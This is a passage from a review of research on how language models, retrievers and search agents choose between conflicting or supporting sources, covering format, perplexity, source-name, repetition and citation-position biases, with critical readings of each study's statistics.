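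The number of entries affects the result. When Liu and colleagues increased it from four to 12, the average ratio against text rose from 0.33 to 0.47 for knowledge graphs and from 0.23 to 0.31 for infoboxes, and the ratio for tables rose similarly. Models also preferred the longer version when both sides had the same format. For example, Qwen3 8B gave the claim from a 12-entry table 1,007 times and the claim from a four-entry table 426 times.

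A preference for detail can be reasonable, since someone who gives many details may know the subject. But these extra entries were mostly other facts about the same person or thing, which are weak evidence about the disputed claim. For example, adding the footbridge's length, width and builder to the travel site's page would not make 2019 more likely to be correct.

However, the number of entries can't explain the whole change in the ranking. Even with 12 entries, tables averaged only about 0.36 against text, below their 0.398 in the matched test. Something else about how the software built the tables or the texts must have mattered, so the order of the three structured formats isn't reliable. The preference for prose over tables and infoboxes is more reliable, because it appeared in all ten models in both experiments.

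Some of that preference may reflect reading mistakes. If a model often fails to find the claim in a table, it will give the prose claim more often even if it doesn't favor prose. A useful control would present each table on its own and count how often the model can report the table's claim.

### Broken separators

Extraction often damages the characters that mark a table's structure. Liu and colleagues imitated this damage by replacing brackets, colons and separators with other characters or blanks, each with a probability of 0.45 or 0.9. They left the words unchanged.

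In their counts, the preference for structured data declined only slightly with such damage, although they write that it falls sharply. At a probability of 0.9, the average ratio against text fell from 0.40 to 0.36 for tables, from 0.34 to 0.31 for knowledge graphs and from 0.23 to 0.21 for infoboxes. When both sides had the same format, all ten models favoured the clean version of a table or infobox over the heavily damaged one, but eight of the ten slightly favoured the damaged version of a knowledge graph.

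A damaged triple still has its subject, relation and object in order, so it reads much like a clumsy sentence. A table depends more on separators to connect each value with its column. This fits the OHRBench results, in which formatting errors hurt answers to questions about tables more than answers to questions about plain text.

### Attention affects omission more than choice

Liu and colleagues then looked for an explanation in the attention of three models, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models were less likely to mention both claims when their attention to the two sources was less equal, with rank correlations between −0.31 and −0.54. But when a model gave only one claim, 82% of the time it was the claim from the source that had received less attention.

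The 82% figure may count combinations of model and format pair rather than individual answers, since Liu and colleagues give it as 82.35%, which matches 14 out of 17. Their published averages cover 18 combinations. If each difference is the first format's attention minus the second's, the format that received less attention was the more popular one in 14 of them.

The paper is also unclear about how attention to a source was measured, describing it in one place as a mean and in another as a total. Text passages were usually longer than the structured versions, so if the mean is per token, a long passage could score low even though it received more attention overall. The 82% figure is therefore weak evidence that models prefer sources they attend to less.

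An intervention gives better evidence, because it changes attention directly. At each step of writing the answer, the software adds up the attention on the first source, *m*₁, and on the second, *m*₂. It then rescales the weight *a* of each token *j* so that both sources receive the average of the two totals:

$$a'_j = a_j \cdot \frac{\bar{m}}{m_s}, \qquad \bar{m} = \frac{m_1+m_2}{2}$$

Here *s* is the source that contains token *j* (the full formula also includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). If the travel site receives 30% of the attention and the engineer's report 10%, the software multiplies the travel site's weights by two thirds and doubles the report's, so each source receives 20%. The relative weights of the tokens within each source stay the same.

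After this change, the share of answers that gave both claims rose from 8.5% to 13.9% for Qwen, from 6.0% to 6.9% for Mistral and from 29% to 36% for Llama. The format preference ratios barely changed, and the preferred format stayed the same in all 18 combinations of model and format pair.

Unequal attention therefore seems to contribute to models leaving out one side, but to have little effect on which side they pick. Any disturbance to attention might make a model less decisive, so a control could disturb it by the same amount without equalising it. Differences in set-up also have a large effect on dual coverage. Llama's dual-coverage rate before the intervention was about twice its 14% in the first experiment, which probably used a compressed version of the model.

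Liu and colleagues suggest that developers who can't adjust a model's attention convert all the evidence to one format. When both sides had the same format, models mentioned both claims 28% to 53% of the time. But conversion can discard evidence, as the single-row table shows, and mentioning both claims more often doesn't make a model better at identifying the right one.

### Does the preference come from pretraining?

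Liu and colleagues suggest that the preferences come from pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They note that the preferences were similar across model families and seven subject areas, and that equalising attention did not remove them. These findings are consistent with their suggestion but don't test it, because Liu and colleagues did not train models on different data.

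Knowledge graphs are a problem for the simplest version of the idea, that models favour formats that appeared more often in training. Lists of triples in brackets are probably much rarer on the web than tables, yet in the first experiment the models favoured knowledge graphs over tables and treated them about as well as prose. Triples may benefit from their similarity to sentences, but that explanation doesn't fit the matched test well either, because tables did better than knowledge graphs there.

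Later training could also be responsible. The tested models had all been trained to follow instructions, and people or other models may have rewarded answers that relied on prose. Running the same test on a model before and after this training would help separate the two explanations.

Figures for the share of each format in training data would also help, but developers rarely publish them. Freeburg (2026) notes in *The Last Fingerprint* that there are no precise public estimates for Markdown, but argues that its share must be large because GitHub stores its documentation in Markdown, Stack Overflow and Reddit use it for posts, and well-known training collections such as The Pile include material from GitHub and Stack Exchange.

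This argument probably overstates how much Markdown is in models' training data. A site may store a post in Markdown, but it usually serves the post as HTML, and the software that prepares training data often reduces that HTML to plain text. The post's headings and tables may be lost in the process.

Freeburg also examined Markdown in models' own writing. The version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training produced 28 Markdown features, such as headings and bullet points, in ten samples, so a model can learn to write Markdown before instruction training. When Freeburg asked 12 instruction-trained models to write essays in plain prose, all of them almost completely stopped using Markdown. These findings don't show that models give more weight to a claim when they read it in Markdown.

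Training collections are starting to keep more of web pages' original structure. For *AICC*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) converted pages from two snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to Markdown, which produced a collection of 7.3 trillion tokens. A small language model labels each block of a page as main content or as something else, such as a menu, and other software converts the main content. In a test on annotated pages, the extracted code blocks had a similarity of 0.91 to the correct ones, compared with 0.13 for Trafilatura, an older rule-based tool. For formulas, the figures were 0.94 and 0.61. Ma and colleagues say that older tools also often flatten complex tables into unstructured text.

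If that is common, many models have been trained on web tables that had already lost their rows and columns, which might make them worse at reading tables or less likely to rely on them. Ma and colleagues did not test this, but they did train one model on their collection and another on text from Trafilatura, with identical filtering. The first averaged 50.82% on 13 benchmarks and the second 49.74%. These scores measure general ability, not which source a model follows when sources conflict. Giving the same two models the contradictory claims from *Format as a Prior* would directly test whether the format of training text affects that preference.

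### Markdown and JSON

Liu and colleagues didn't include Markdown in their comparison of formats, although nearly all the search results in Selvam and Ghosh's data contained it. The closest evidence on Markdown measures accuracy on ordinary questions rather than the choice between conflicting sources.

In *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026) split retrieved passages into single facts and wrote each as a JSON record, which labels every value. The records also had blank fields for information such as dates and confidence scores. On MuSiQue, where each question needs several facts, this lowered the average F1 score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini by 0.078, from 0.315 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Scores fell by 0.040 on HotpotQA but rose by 0.012 on FEVER, a fact-checking test.

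Replacing JSON with Markdown removed the loss on MuSiQue. When the researchers filled in all the extra fields, Markdown still scored 0.040 below the original passages, about half of JSON's loss of 0.077. Markdown also used 33% to 46% fewer tokens than JSON.

Comparing JSON with Markdown is more informative than comparing either with the original passages, because both notations contained the same separate facts, whereas the passages kept each fact in its surrounding text. Splitting a passage can remove the links between facts that a question depends on. Zerhoudi and colleagues suspect that this lowered scores on TimeQA, a set of questions about how facts change over time. Adding each fact's start and end dates raised scores by 0.220 on TempLAMA, where a model only has to find the fact for a given year, but on TimeQA the dated records scored 0.045 below the original passages.

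A structured record can therefore help when it states exactly what the question needs. For the bridge question, a record with the label "reopened" and the value "2021" might work better than three paragraphs of engineering prose. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the record could still have less influence on the model's answer if the travel site's prose said 2019, but no experiment here compares Markdown with prose when the two disagree.

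### Earlier work on style and appearance

In an earlier study of conflicting evidence, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein found that a document's style mattered little. They collected web passages that gave opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", in both orders, and measured each passage's *win rate*, the share of its comparisons in which the model gave that passage's answer.

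Wan and colleagues had a language model edit the "yes" passages to find out what affects the win rate. As a baseline, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end, which should make no difference to a sensible reader. Compared with that baseline, adding scientific references or a more objective tone had no effect or made the passage less convincing. Edits that made the passage look more relevant raised the win rate substantially, even when they only added a sentence saying that the text was about the question.

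These results don't contradict *Format as a Prior*, because Wan and colleagues studied differences within prose. Their software extracted plain text from each page and kept the most relevant 512 tokens, without page headings, web addresses or dates. They also tested old models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Still, the relevance effect may help explain some preferences between formats. A sentence that names the footbridge and says it reopened in 2019 repeats much of the question's wording, while a table cell containing "2021" repeats none of it.

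In *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Chiang and Lee (2024) paired web pages that gave opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, then swapped their publication dates, sources or visual appearance. Swapping the dates could change most models' answers, while swapping the sources had very little effect. Appearance strongly affected the answers of Claude 3, a 2024 model that could process images. An ordinary RAG system passes on only text, so its model would not be affected by appearance, but an agent that works from screenshots could be influenced by how polished a travel site looks beside a scanned inspection report.

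## Preferences for familiar wording and familiar sources

Two documents in the same format can still differ in how predictable their wording is and how well known their publisher is. The travel site's page about the Tarn Hollow footbridge probably has the advantage over the engineer's report in both respects. It consists largely of stock phrases, which a language model may have written, and the site's name probably appears in training data far more often than a county engineering office's.

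### Why model-written text has low perplexity

As a formula, the perplexity of a text *d* with *n* tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(d) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that a language model gives token *w*ᵢ after the tokens before it. Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is 0.01 to the power of −¼, or about 3.2. If a more ordinary word with a probability of 0.4 replaces the last one, the perplexity falls to about 2.2.

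A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among tokens that it rates as probable, so its wording tends to be ordinary. A lower temperature setting makes it favour the most probable tokens more strongly. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, two options with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06. Different models also learn from much of the same text, so wording that one model rates as probable will often have a low perplexity under another. People don't choose their words this way, and their writing usually has a higher perplexity.

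### Do retrievers reward low perplexity?

Several studies have found that dense retrievers rank model-written passages above human-written ones with nearly the same content. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, argued that low perplexity causes this preference. They had Llama 2 rewrite human passages at several temperatures, keeping the meaning about the same. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity, and the retriever ANCE gave that text higher relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity and relevance score was stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets. However, these correlations use averages for a few temperatures, and the correlation across single passages could be much weaker.

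The rewrites might also have differed slightly in meaning, so Wang and colleagues used a statistical method called instrumental variables. It requires something that changes the suspected cause but can't affect the outcome in any other way. They used whether a person or a model had written the passage. With only two possible values, the method amounts to dividing one difference by another:

$$\beta = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{model}} - \bar{R}_{\text{human}}}{\bar{P}_{\text{model}} - \bar{P}_{\text{human}}}$$

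*R̄* is the average relevance score and *P̄* is the average perplexity. If rewriting lowers the average perplexity from 30 to 20 and raises the average score from 0.70 to 0.74, then β is 0.04/−10, or −0.004 per unit of perplexity.

Wang and colleagues estimated β for six retrievers on three datasets. Ten of the 18 estimates were significantly negative, as their explanation predicts. These included five of the six for web searches but only one of the six for scientific papers.

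The method's main weakness is that its formula attributes the whole difference in scores to perplexity, on the assumption that authorship has no other effect on them. But rewriting can also change a passage's length, its choice of words and how directly it makes its point. If a retriever responds to any of these, the estimate includes that response in the effect of perplexity. The ten significant results are therefore better evidence that retrievers favour the rewrites than that perplexity is the reason.

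Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Many retrievers start as language models trained to predict missing words and are then trained to match queries with passages. Under simplifying assumptions, the two training objectives pull a passage's vector in related directions, so changes that make its words easier to predict also raise its relevance score. One assumption is that the vectors of a query and a relevant passage point in exactly the same direction, which is only approximately true in real retrievers.

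### A correction that overshoots

If β were right, removing the preference would be simple. Wang and colleagues' correction subtracts the estimated effect of perplexity from each score:

$$\tilde{R} = \hat{R} - \beta P$$

Because β is usually negative, this raises the scores of passages with high perplexity. To measure the result, they put the human and model-written versions of the passages in one collection and calculated

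$$\text{Relative } \Delta = 100 \times \frac{H - L}{(H+L)/2}$$

*H* is the retriever's nDCG score when only the human versions count as relevant, and *L* is its score when only the model-written versions do. Zero means no preference, and negative values mean the retriever favours model-written text. The table gives the values before and after correction for four of the retrievers, with β estimated from 128 web-search examples.

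| Retriever | Web searches | COVID-19 research | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −23.7 → +5.9 | −39.6 → −18.4 | −2.9 → +29.2 |
| ANCE | −21.0 → +35.0 | −33.6 → −1.9 | −1.6 → +26.3 |
| TAS-B | −49.2 → −10.0 | −73.4 → −37.4 | −1.9 → +23.5 |
| Contriever | −21.9 → −5.3 | −62.3 → −31.3 | −7.0 → +1.6 |

The correction left much of the preference in place on COVID-19 research. On scientific papers, where there was little preference to correct, the correction gave three of these retrievers a strong preference for human text. Most losses in ranking quality were under two points, but BERT's score on COVID-19 research fell from 53.7 to 45.9.

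The correction would also raise the score of any other text with high perplexity. For example, if extraction had garbled a table in the engineer's report, the garbled version would get a larger boost than a clean one.

### What training on search data changes

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, pointed out that earlier studies had tested only finished retrievers, which had usually been fine-tuned on MS MARCO. They compared four retrievers before and after this fine-tuning. Before it, the retrievers had learned to match texts without human relevance labels. The table shows Relative Δ for the top result on SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, and NQ320K, a collection based on Natural Questions.

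| Retriever | SciFact before | SciFact after | NQ320K before | NQ320K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-TQGen+ | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

Before fine-tuning on MS MARCO, four of the eight values showed a preference for model-written text, and afterwards seven did. Three of the eight values moved away from model-written text, although Xion and Nejdl conclude that the fine-tuning consistently shifts rankings towards it. In all three cases, the retriever had a very strong preference for model-written text before fine-tuning.

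Some of these values also depend on very few queries. After fine-tuning, Hybrid-TQGen+ scored 3.0 for human versions and 6.7 for model-written ones on SciFact, or about 9 and 20 of the 300 test queries. Before fine-tuning it had scored 21.7 and 24.3, so the extra training made it much worse at finding the right passage in either version.

The training text strongly affected the retrievers' preferences. When Xion and Nejdl fine-tuned them on human-written passages from NQ320K instead, all four favoured human text on that collection, with values from +32.6 to +96.4. Contriever had the highest value, but when they trained it on Llama 2's rewrites of the same passages, its value was −49.7.

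They also tested the perplexity explanation directly. They attached the word-predicting layer of BERT, an early language model, to each retriever to calculate perplexity from the retriever's own representation of the text. Then they counted how often the version with the lower perplexity also got the higher relevance score. The rates were close to or below the 50% expected by chance. On SciFact, Contriever's rate was 42.2% before training on MS MARCO. After training, Contriever favoured model-written text, but its rate was still only 46.1%.

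This is good evidence against perplexity as the main cue, but the measurement may be inaccurate because the retrievers' vectors changed during training while the attached layer stayed the same. Wang and colleagues used a similar combination and report that it still predicted words fairly well. They also found that the retrievers that were better at predicting words were better at ranking passages, except for Contriever.

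### Surface cues in relevance labels

Fine-tuning a retriever on human-written passages can teach it to prefer model-written text if the passages labelled relevant resemble that text. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) looked for such a resemblance. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets and measured each kind of text's share of the top five places, giving higher places more weight. Their score is the human-written share minus the model-written share. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative score again indicates a preference for model-written text.

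For the five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels, all 70 scores were negative, meaning that the retrievers preferred model-written text. For three retrievers trained without such labels, 16 of 42 scores were negative, and fine-tuning on MS MARCO raised that number to 38. Fine-tuning moved eight of the 42 scores towards human text, and all eight were already negative. The exceptions in Xion and Nejdl's experiment show the same pattern. Training on MS MARCO seems to move retrievers towards a moderate preference for model-written text, including those that started with a stronger one.

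Huang and colleagues then compared the passages labelled relevant in MS MARCO with the rest of the collection. The relevant passages had lower perplexity on average and used slightly rarer, more specific words. Model-written passages differed from human ones in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones can therefore pick up cues that also favour model-written text.

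Perplexity was only a small part of this. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, its correlation with relevance scores was between −0.021 and −0.033. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores, so other cues probably matter more.

The retrievers' vectors support this broader explanation. Huang and colleagues calculated the average difference between the vectors of relevant and irrelevant passages, and the average difference between those of model-written and human passages. The two pointed in similar directions. They then removed the part of each passage's vector that lay along the second direction:

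$$v' = v - \langle v, n\rangle\, n$$

Here *v* is the passage's vector, *n* is the direction scaled to length 1, and the angle brackets denote how far *v* extends along *n*. On five datasets, this reduced the average preference to 10% of its original size for ANCE, but only to 67% for DRAGON and 65% for TAS-B.

Huang and colleagues also varied the irrelevant passages used in training. When these were passages labelled relevant to other queries, the surface cues were less useful for identifying relevant passages, and the average preference was −0.023. Adding hard examples, which look relevant but lack the label, strengthened the preference to −0.097. The retriever with the weaker preference also ranked passages less accurately. Hard examples differ from the others in more than surface cues, and Huang and colleagues describe relevance labels as a plausible contributor, not the only cause.

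Most of the findings in this dispute are compatible. Retrievers may learn several cues from relevance labels, including low perplexity. Rewrites generated at lower temperatures would then score higher on average, even though perplexity poorly predicts which of two passages will rank higher. It is harder to defend Wang and colleagues' claim that the preference is inherent in retrievers built on pretrained language models, since several such retrievers favoured human text before fine-tuning.

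### Passages written to answer the question

A preference can also appear when a model writes the answer. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave models two passages of similar length in random order, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one that a language model had written for the question. They kept only questions for which one passage alone led the model to the right answer and the other alone led it to a wrong one. The table shows how often each model was right on Natural Questions when it had both passages and had written one of them itself.

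| Model | Generated passage was right | Retrieved passage was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9% | 14.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 90.2% | 18.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8% | 21.5% |

The models mostly followed the generated passage, whether it was right or wrong, possibly because it matched their answers from memory. To check this, the researchers selected questions for which the model's answer from memory differed from the answers in both passages. GPT-3.5 still followed the generated passage 67.8% of the time and the retrieved one 12.9%.

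Similarity to the question explained the preference better. On TriviaQA, the generated passages were wrong but shared more words with the question than the retrieved passages did, with an average overlap of 0.37 against 0.18. The preference was usually stronger where this gap was larger, which fits the relevance effect that Wan and colleagues found with web pages.

Completeness mattered too. The retrieved passages were pieces of longer articles, while the generated ones were complete short texts. When the researchers had a model write a longer text and cut it to the same length, the preference weakened. They measured it as

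$$\mathrm{DiffGR} = \frac{g - r}{g + r}$$

where *g* and *r* are the shares of answers that match the generated and retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, cutting the generated text lowered GPT-3.5's score from 0.75 to 0.48 and Llama 2 13B's from 0.61 to 0.22. It made almost no difference whether the cut came at the end of a sentence or in the middle, so what seems to matter is whether the passage finishes its explanation.

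These findings don't show that the models preferred passages because a machine wrote them. A person who wrote a short, complete answer to the exact question would have given their passage the same advantages, and content farms write this way for popular searches. The models usually preferred their own passages more strongly than those of other models, which would fit an effect of familiar wording. But the experiment did not vary perplexity separately. Its models also date from 2023, so the size of the effect may be very different today.

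### Publishers' names

Search results usually include the name or address of each source. Chiang and Lee found that swapping these made little difference, but the web pages in their tests also contained arguments, which may have mattered more than the names.

In *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), there was nothing else to go on. The researchers created 7,440 pairs of contradictory facts about fictional people, places and products, with both versions equally plausible. They put both in tables to exclude effects of format, then attributed each to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user. The models had to choose between the two facts. Source-name preference is the change in the probability of fact A when the sources are named:

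$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

For example, if naming the engineer's office and a travel blogger raises the probability of "2021" from 0.50 to 0.62, SP is 0.12. The researchers averaged this difference over both orders of the tables.

In tests of 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, 11 preferred information from both kinds of institution, government agencies and newspapers, to information from both kinds of individual. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second. The models also favoured newspapers with more readers and social media users with more followers. Adding a "can't be answered" option left the ranking the same in 11 models. Because the source names were invented, the models can't have learned the reputation of any particular source and must have learned associations with types of source.

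Such a preference can be reasonable. Suppose 2019 and 2021 are the only possible years and equally likely at first. If the engineer's office gets such dates right 95% of the time and a travel site 70%, and their errors are independent, the odds in favour of 2021 are

$$\frac{0.95/0.05}{0.70/0.30} \approx 8.1$$

which is a probability of about 89%. A model that ignored the names would have to treat the two years as equally likely.

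### Repetition can outweigh the source

By the same calculation, if two more travel sites checked the date independently and also give 2019, the odds for 2021 should fall to about 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. If they only copied the first site, they add no evidence and the probability should stay at 89%.

Schuster and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They set a government agency against social media users in three ways:

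| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points |
| The same user's table twice | 30.0 points |

The models mostly responded to the number of tables rather than the number of people they came from. All 13 models preferred one user's claim to the government's when that user's table appeared twice, but the models still preferred the government's claim when two users shared one table. Several copies of the travel site's text in the search results could therefore outweigh the engineer's report.

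An instruction to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 4B, with a method similar to Pos2Distill. The original model answers without repetition, and training makes the new model give the same probabilities with it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(C)\,\|\,S(C)\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(C)\,\|\,S(C_{\text{rep}})\big)$$

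*T* is the original model's distribution over the answers, and *S* is the new model's. *C* contains each table once, and *C*ᵣₑₚ repeats one of them. The first term keeps the model's preferences stable when no table is repeated, and the second reduces the effect of repetition. The researchers set λ to 0.2, which gives most of the weight to the second term.

Training used only newspapers and private persons as sources, and the test used the other two types, government sources and social media users. Training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, when a government source was compared with no named source. The preference for the government source fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. When a government source was compared with social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

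This improvement is large, but it was measured on one small model choosing between two short answers. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing duplicate tables would have worked just as well in this test. They argue that real search results are harder to deduplicate because copies vary in wording and agreement between independent sources is worth keeping. But their training doesn't distinguish copies from independent agreement either. It also made the effect of a true majority in two tables more like its effect in one table, so it could make a model give too little weight to several sources that had actually checked the date.

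### Agents choosing from live search results

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied agents built on 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as they searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. Because real websites differ in what they offer as well as in name, the researchers compared results from different sites that met the same user requirements. A language model judged which requirements each result met without seeing the site's name. The researchers repeated each search with the list of results rotated so that every result appeared once in every position.

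All 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others in each of the three areas, and their preferences largely overlapped. For example, all of them favoured Walmart, by 11 to 25 percentage points over an average site. Ten favoured Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia.

The preference could also outweigh the user's requirements. One analysis covered pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent selected the worse one in a median of 68% of cases. When the sites were reversed, it selected the worse one in 2%.

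These figures don't isolate the effect of a site's name. The judge used only titles and snippets, and agents may have responded to details outside the list of requirements, such as a clearer description. Those details could make a site "favoured" and also explain why its results won the unequal comparisons. The experiments that changed the labels are better evidence. Hiding the sites' names and addresses weakened the preference, and attaching a favoured site's name to the same result made every model select that result more often in all three areas.

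*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a case study of news articles. For every one of 3,855 events, the study used three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted with the names, and the models chose right-leaning articles more often under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Without this swap, researchers could mistake a preference for certain outlets for a preference for their political views.

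### Judgement or familiarity

Some of these preferences vary sensibly with the subject, which a simple preference for the best-known name would not explain. When Khan and colleagues attached different journals to equivalent papers, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% for papers on computer vision. The models chose the retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

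Other preferences are harder to justify because they depend on the form of a name or credential, which carries no extra information about reliability. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when given its name, but only 53% when given its X handle instead. Some models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the text gave it in years or as a founding year. Impostors could exploit these preferences by imitating a form that models favour.

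How often a source's name appears in training data doesn't fully explain how models rank it. Khan and colleagues searched ten collections of training text for documents that mention both an outlet and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low with the models, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high. This tests only one phrase, but it suggests that models also learn something about a source's reputation, which may be wrong or out of date.

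Training on choices can also add new preferences. When Song and colleagues trained agents with DPO on examples in which one site usually had the better item, the agents learned to favour that site. Balancing the examples could reduce an existing preference. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect in retrievers, which learned to favour a feature that happened to accompany the right choice in training.

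Song and colleagues also propose that agents use a site's reputation to fill in missing information. For example, if a hotel's listing doesn't say whether breakfast is included, an agent may have no better option than to guess based on the site. Supplying the missing details reduced the preference, and so did a prompt that countered preconceptions about the site. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, but this prompt changed little and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the wording of the prompts may not explain the difference in results.

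As with rank, how much a model should trust a source's name depends on what other evidence it has. If a snippet gives only the year, it is sensible to prefer the county engineer to a travel site. If the walker's blog includes a dated photograph of the reopening, the photograph should outweigh the blog's obscurity. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions good in general, but warn that lobbyists can capture institutions and that individuals from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account.

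## Which of several supporting sources gets cited

A model that correctly dates the Tarn Hollow footbridge's reopening to 2021 can cite the walker's blog, the engineer's report or both. The choice matters to publishers, who want citations to bring them readers, and to users who want to check the year in the best available record.

Two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on what determines which source a model cites. Vishwakarma and colleagues found that models nearly always cited the source listed first, and that layout made little difference. Selvam and Ghosh found that order had a small and unreliable effect, but that structured text got a source cited more often.

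### Two sources and usually one citation

Vishwakarma and colleagues started from 100 product reviews in 50 categories. GPT-4o replaced brand and publisher names with invented ones, so that familiarity couldn't affect the choice. It then wrote pairs of versions that differed in one feature. In one pair, the confident version says that a cleaning robot delivers 30,000 pascals of suction, and the hedged version says that it might.

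The experiment covered 18 features, each with 80 pairs, and used three wordings of the question for each pair. Six models received the two versions as if they were web search results, with an instruction to cite exact web addresses. For 17 of the features, each pair appeared five times in each order. The other feature was position itself, so its pairs appeared in only one order. Each model completed 42,000 trials, for a total of 252,000.

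The outcome was which source the answer cited first, and the results are odds ratios. If a model cites version A first with probability *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). With no preference the odds would be 1 to 1, so the ratio of the two is

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{0.5/0.5} = \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{\mathrm{OR}}{1+\mathrm{OR}}$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no preference, 3 means that the model cites A first 75% of the time, and 100 means 99%. The researchers estimated the ratios with a statistical model that lets some pairs favour A more than others, so each ratio describes a typical pair. These are six of the 18 comparisons:

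| Version A and version B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second position | >10,000 | >10,000 | >10,000 | 2,002 | 1,795 | >10,000 |
| On topic and off topic | >10,000 | >10,000 | >10,000 | 221 | >10,000 | >10,000 |
| Price and no price | >10,000 | >10,000 | 36.1 | 7.82 | 6.26 | 30.4 |
| Recent date and old date | >10,000 | >10,000 | 68.7 | 14.4 | 1,494 | >10,000 |
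| Structured and dense text | 1.68 | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.25 |
| Grouped and scattered information | 2.21 | 3.87 | 2.49 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.57 |

The odds ratio for position was above 1,700 in every model, but its exact size means very little. Each model had at most 1,200 trials in the position test, so the highest finite odds a simple count could give are 1,199 to 1, if the model cited the second source first only once. If it never did, the odds would be infinite. The values of 1,795 and 2,002 are above that limit, so they depend partly on the assumptions of the statistical model. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat ratios above 10,000 as decisive wins, not as measurements. The safest reading is that, for most pairs, the models nearly always cited the first source.

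### Citing the first of two equals

The two sources in the position test were meant to be equivalent, with the same facts, prices and specifications, and lengths within 5% of each other. A model had no reason to prefer either, and most answers cited only one source, so citing the first may have been a harmless way to break a tie.

It would be more worrying if models cited a worse source because it came first. They usually don't seem to when the worse source is off-topic. The on-topic source came second in half of those trials, and such high ratios would be hard to reach unless the models usually cited it anyway. Smaller differences in quality are harder to judge because the paper reports only the effects of the 17 other features. Its statistical model also estimates an effect of order for each one, which would show how often a somewhat better source went uncited because it came second.

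Vishwakarma and colleagues also overstate how consistent some of their results are. They describe topic, price, a recent date and position as "gatekeepers" with odds ratios above 100 in all six models, but in their own table this is true only of topic and position. The ratio for price was below 100 in four models, and the ratio for date in two. Prices and recent dates still helped in every model, but at an odds ratio of 6.26, the page without a price still gets about 14% of first citations, so the missing price does not exclude it.

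All three researchers work for Sprinklr, a marketing-software company, and they turned the results into a checklist for teams that want more citations. Sprinklr has an interest in finding that editing a page can get it cited more often. The researchers' conclusion about layout goes against that interest, since adding headings and lists is an easy edit to sell.

The conclusion that formatting had no impact is also stronger than the results support. It is roughly right for structured text, where the odds ratios correspond to between 44% and 63% of first citations. But grouping scattered information had an odds ratio of 3.87 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 79% of first citations. Neither feature had a statistically significant effect in enough models to meet the paper's standard for a consistent effect.

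The tie-break could also hide a preference for a layout. Suppose a model always cites whichever of two equivalent sources comes first. If each pair is shown in both orders, the structured and dense versions are each cited in half of the trials, and the odds ratio is exactly 1. A slight preference for structured text would not show up in the results, because order would determine every citation.

### Swapping two documents in a real search

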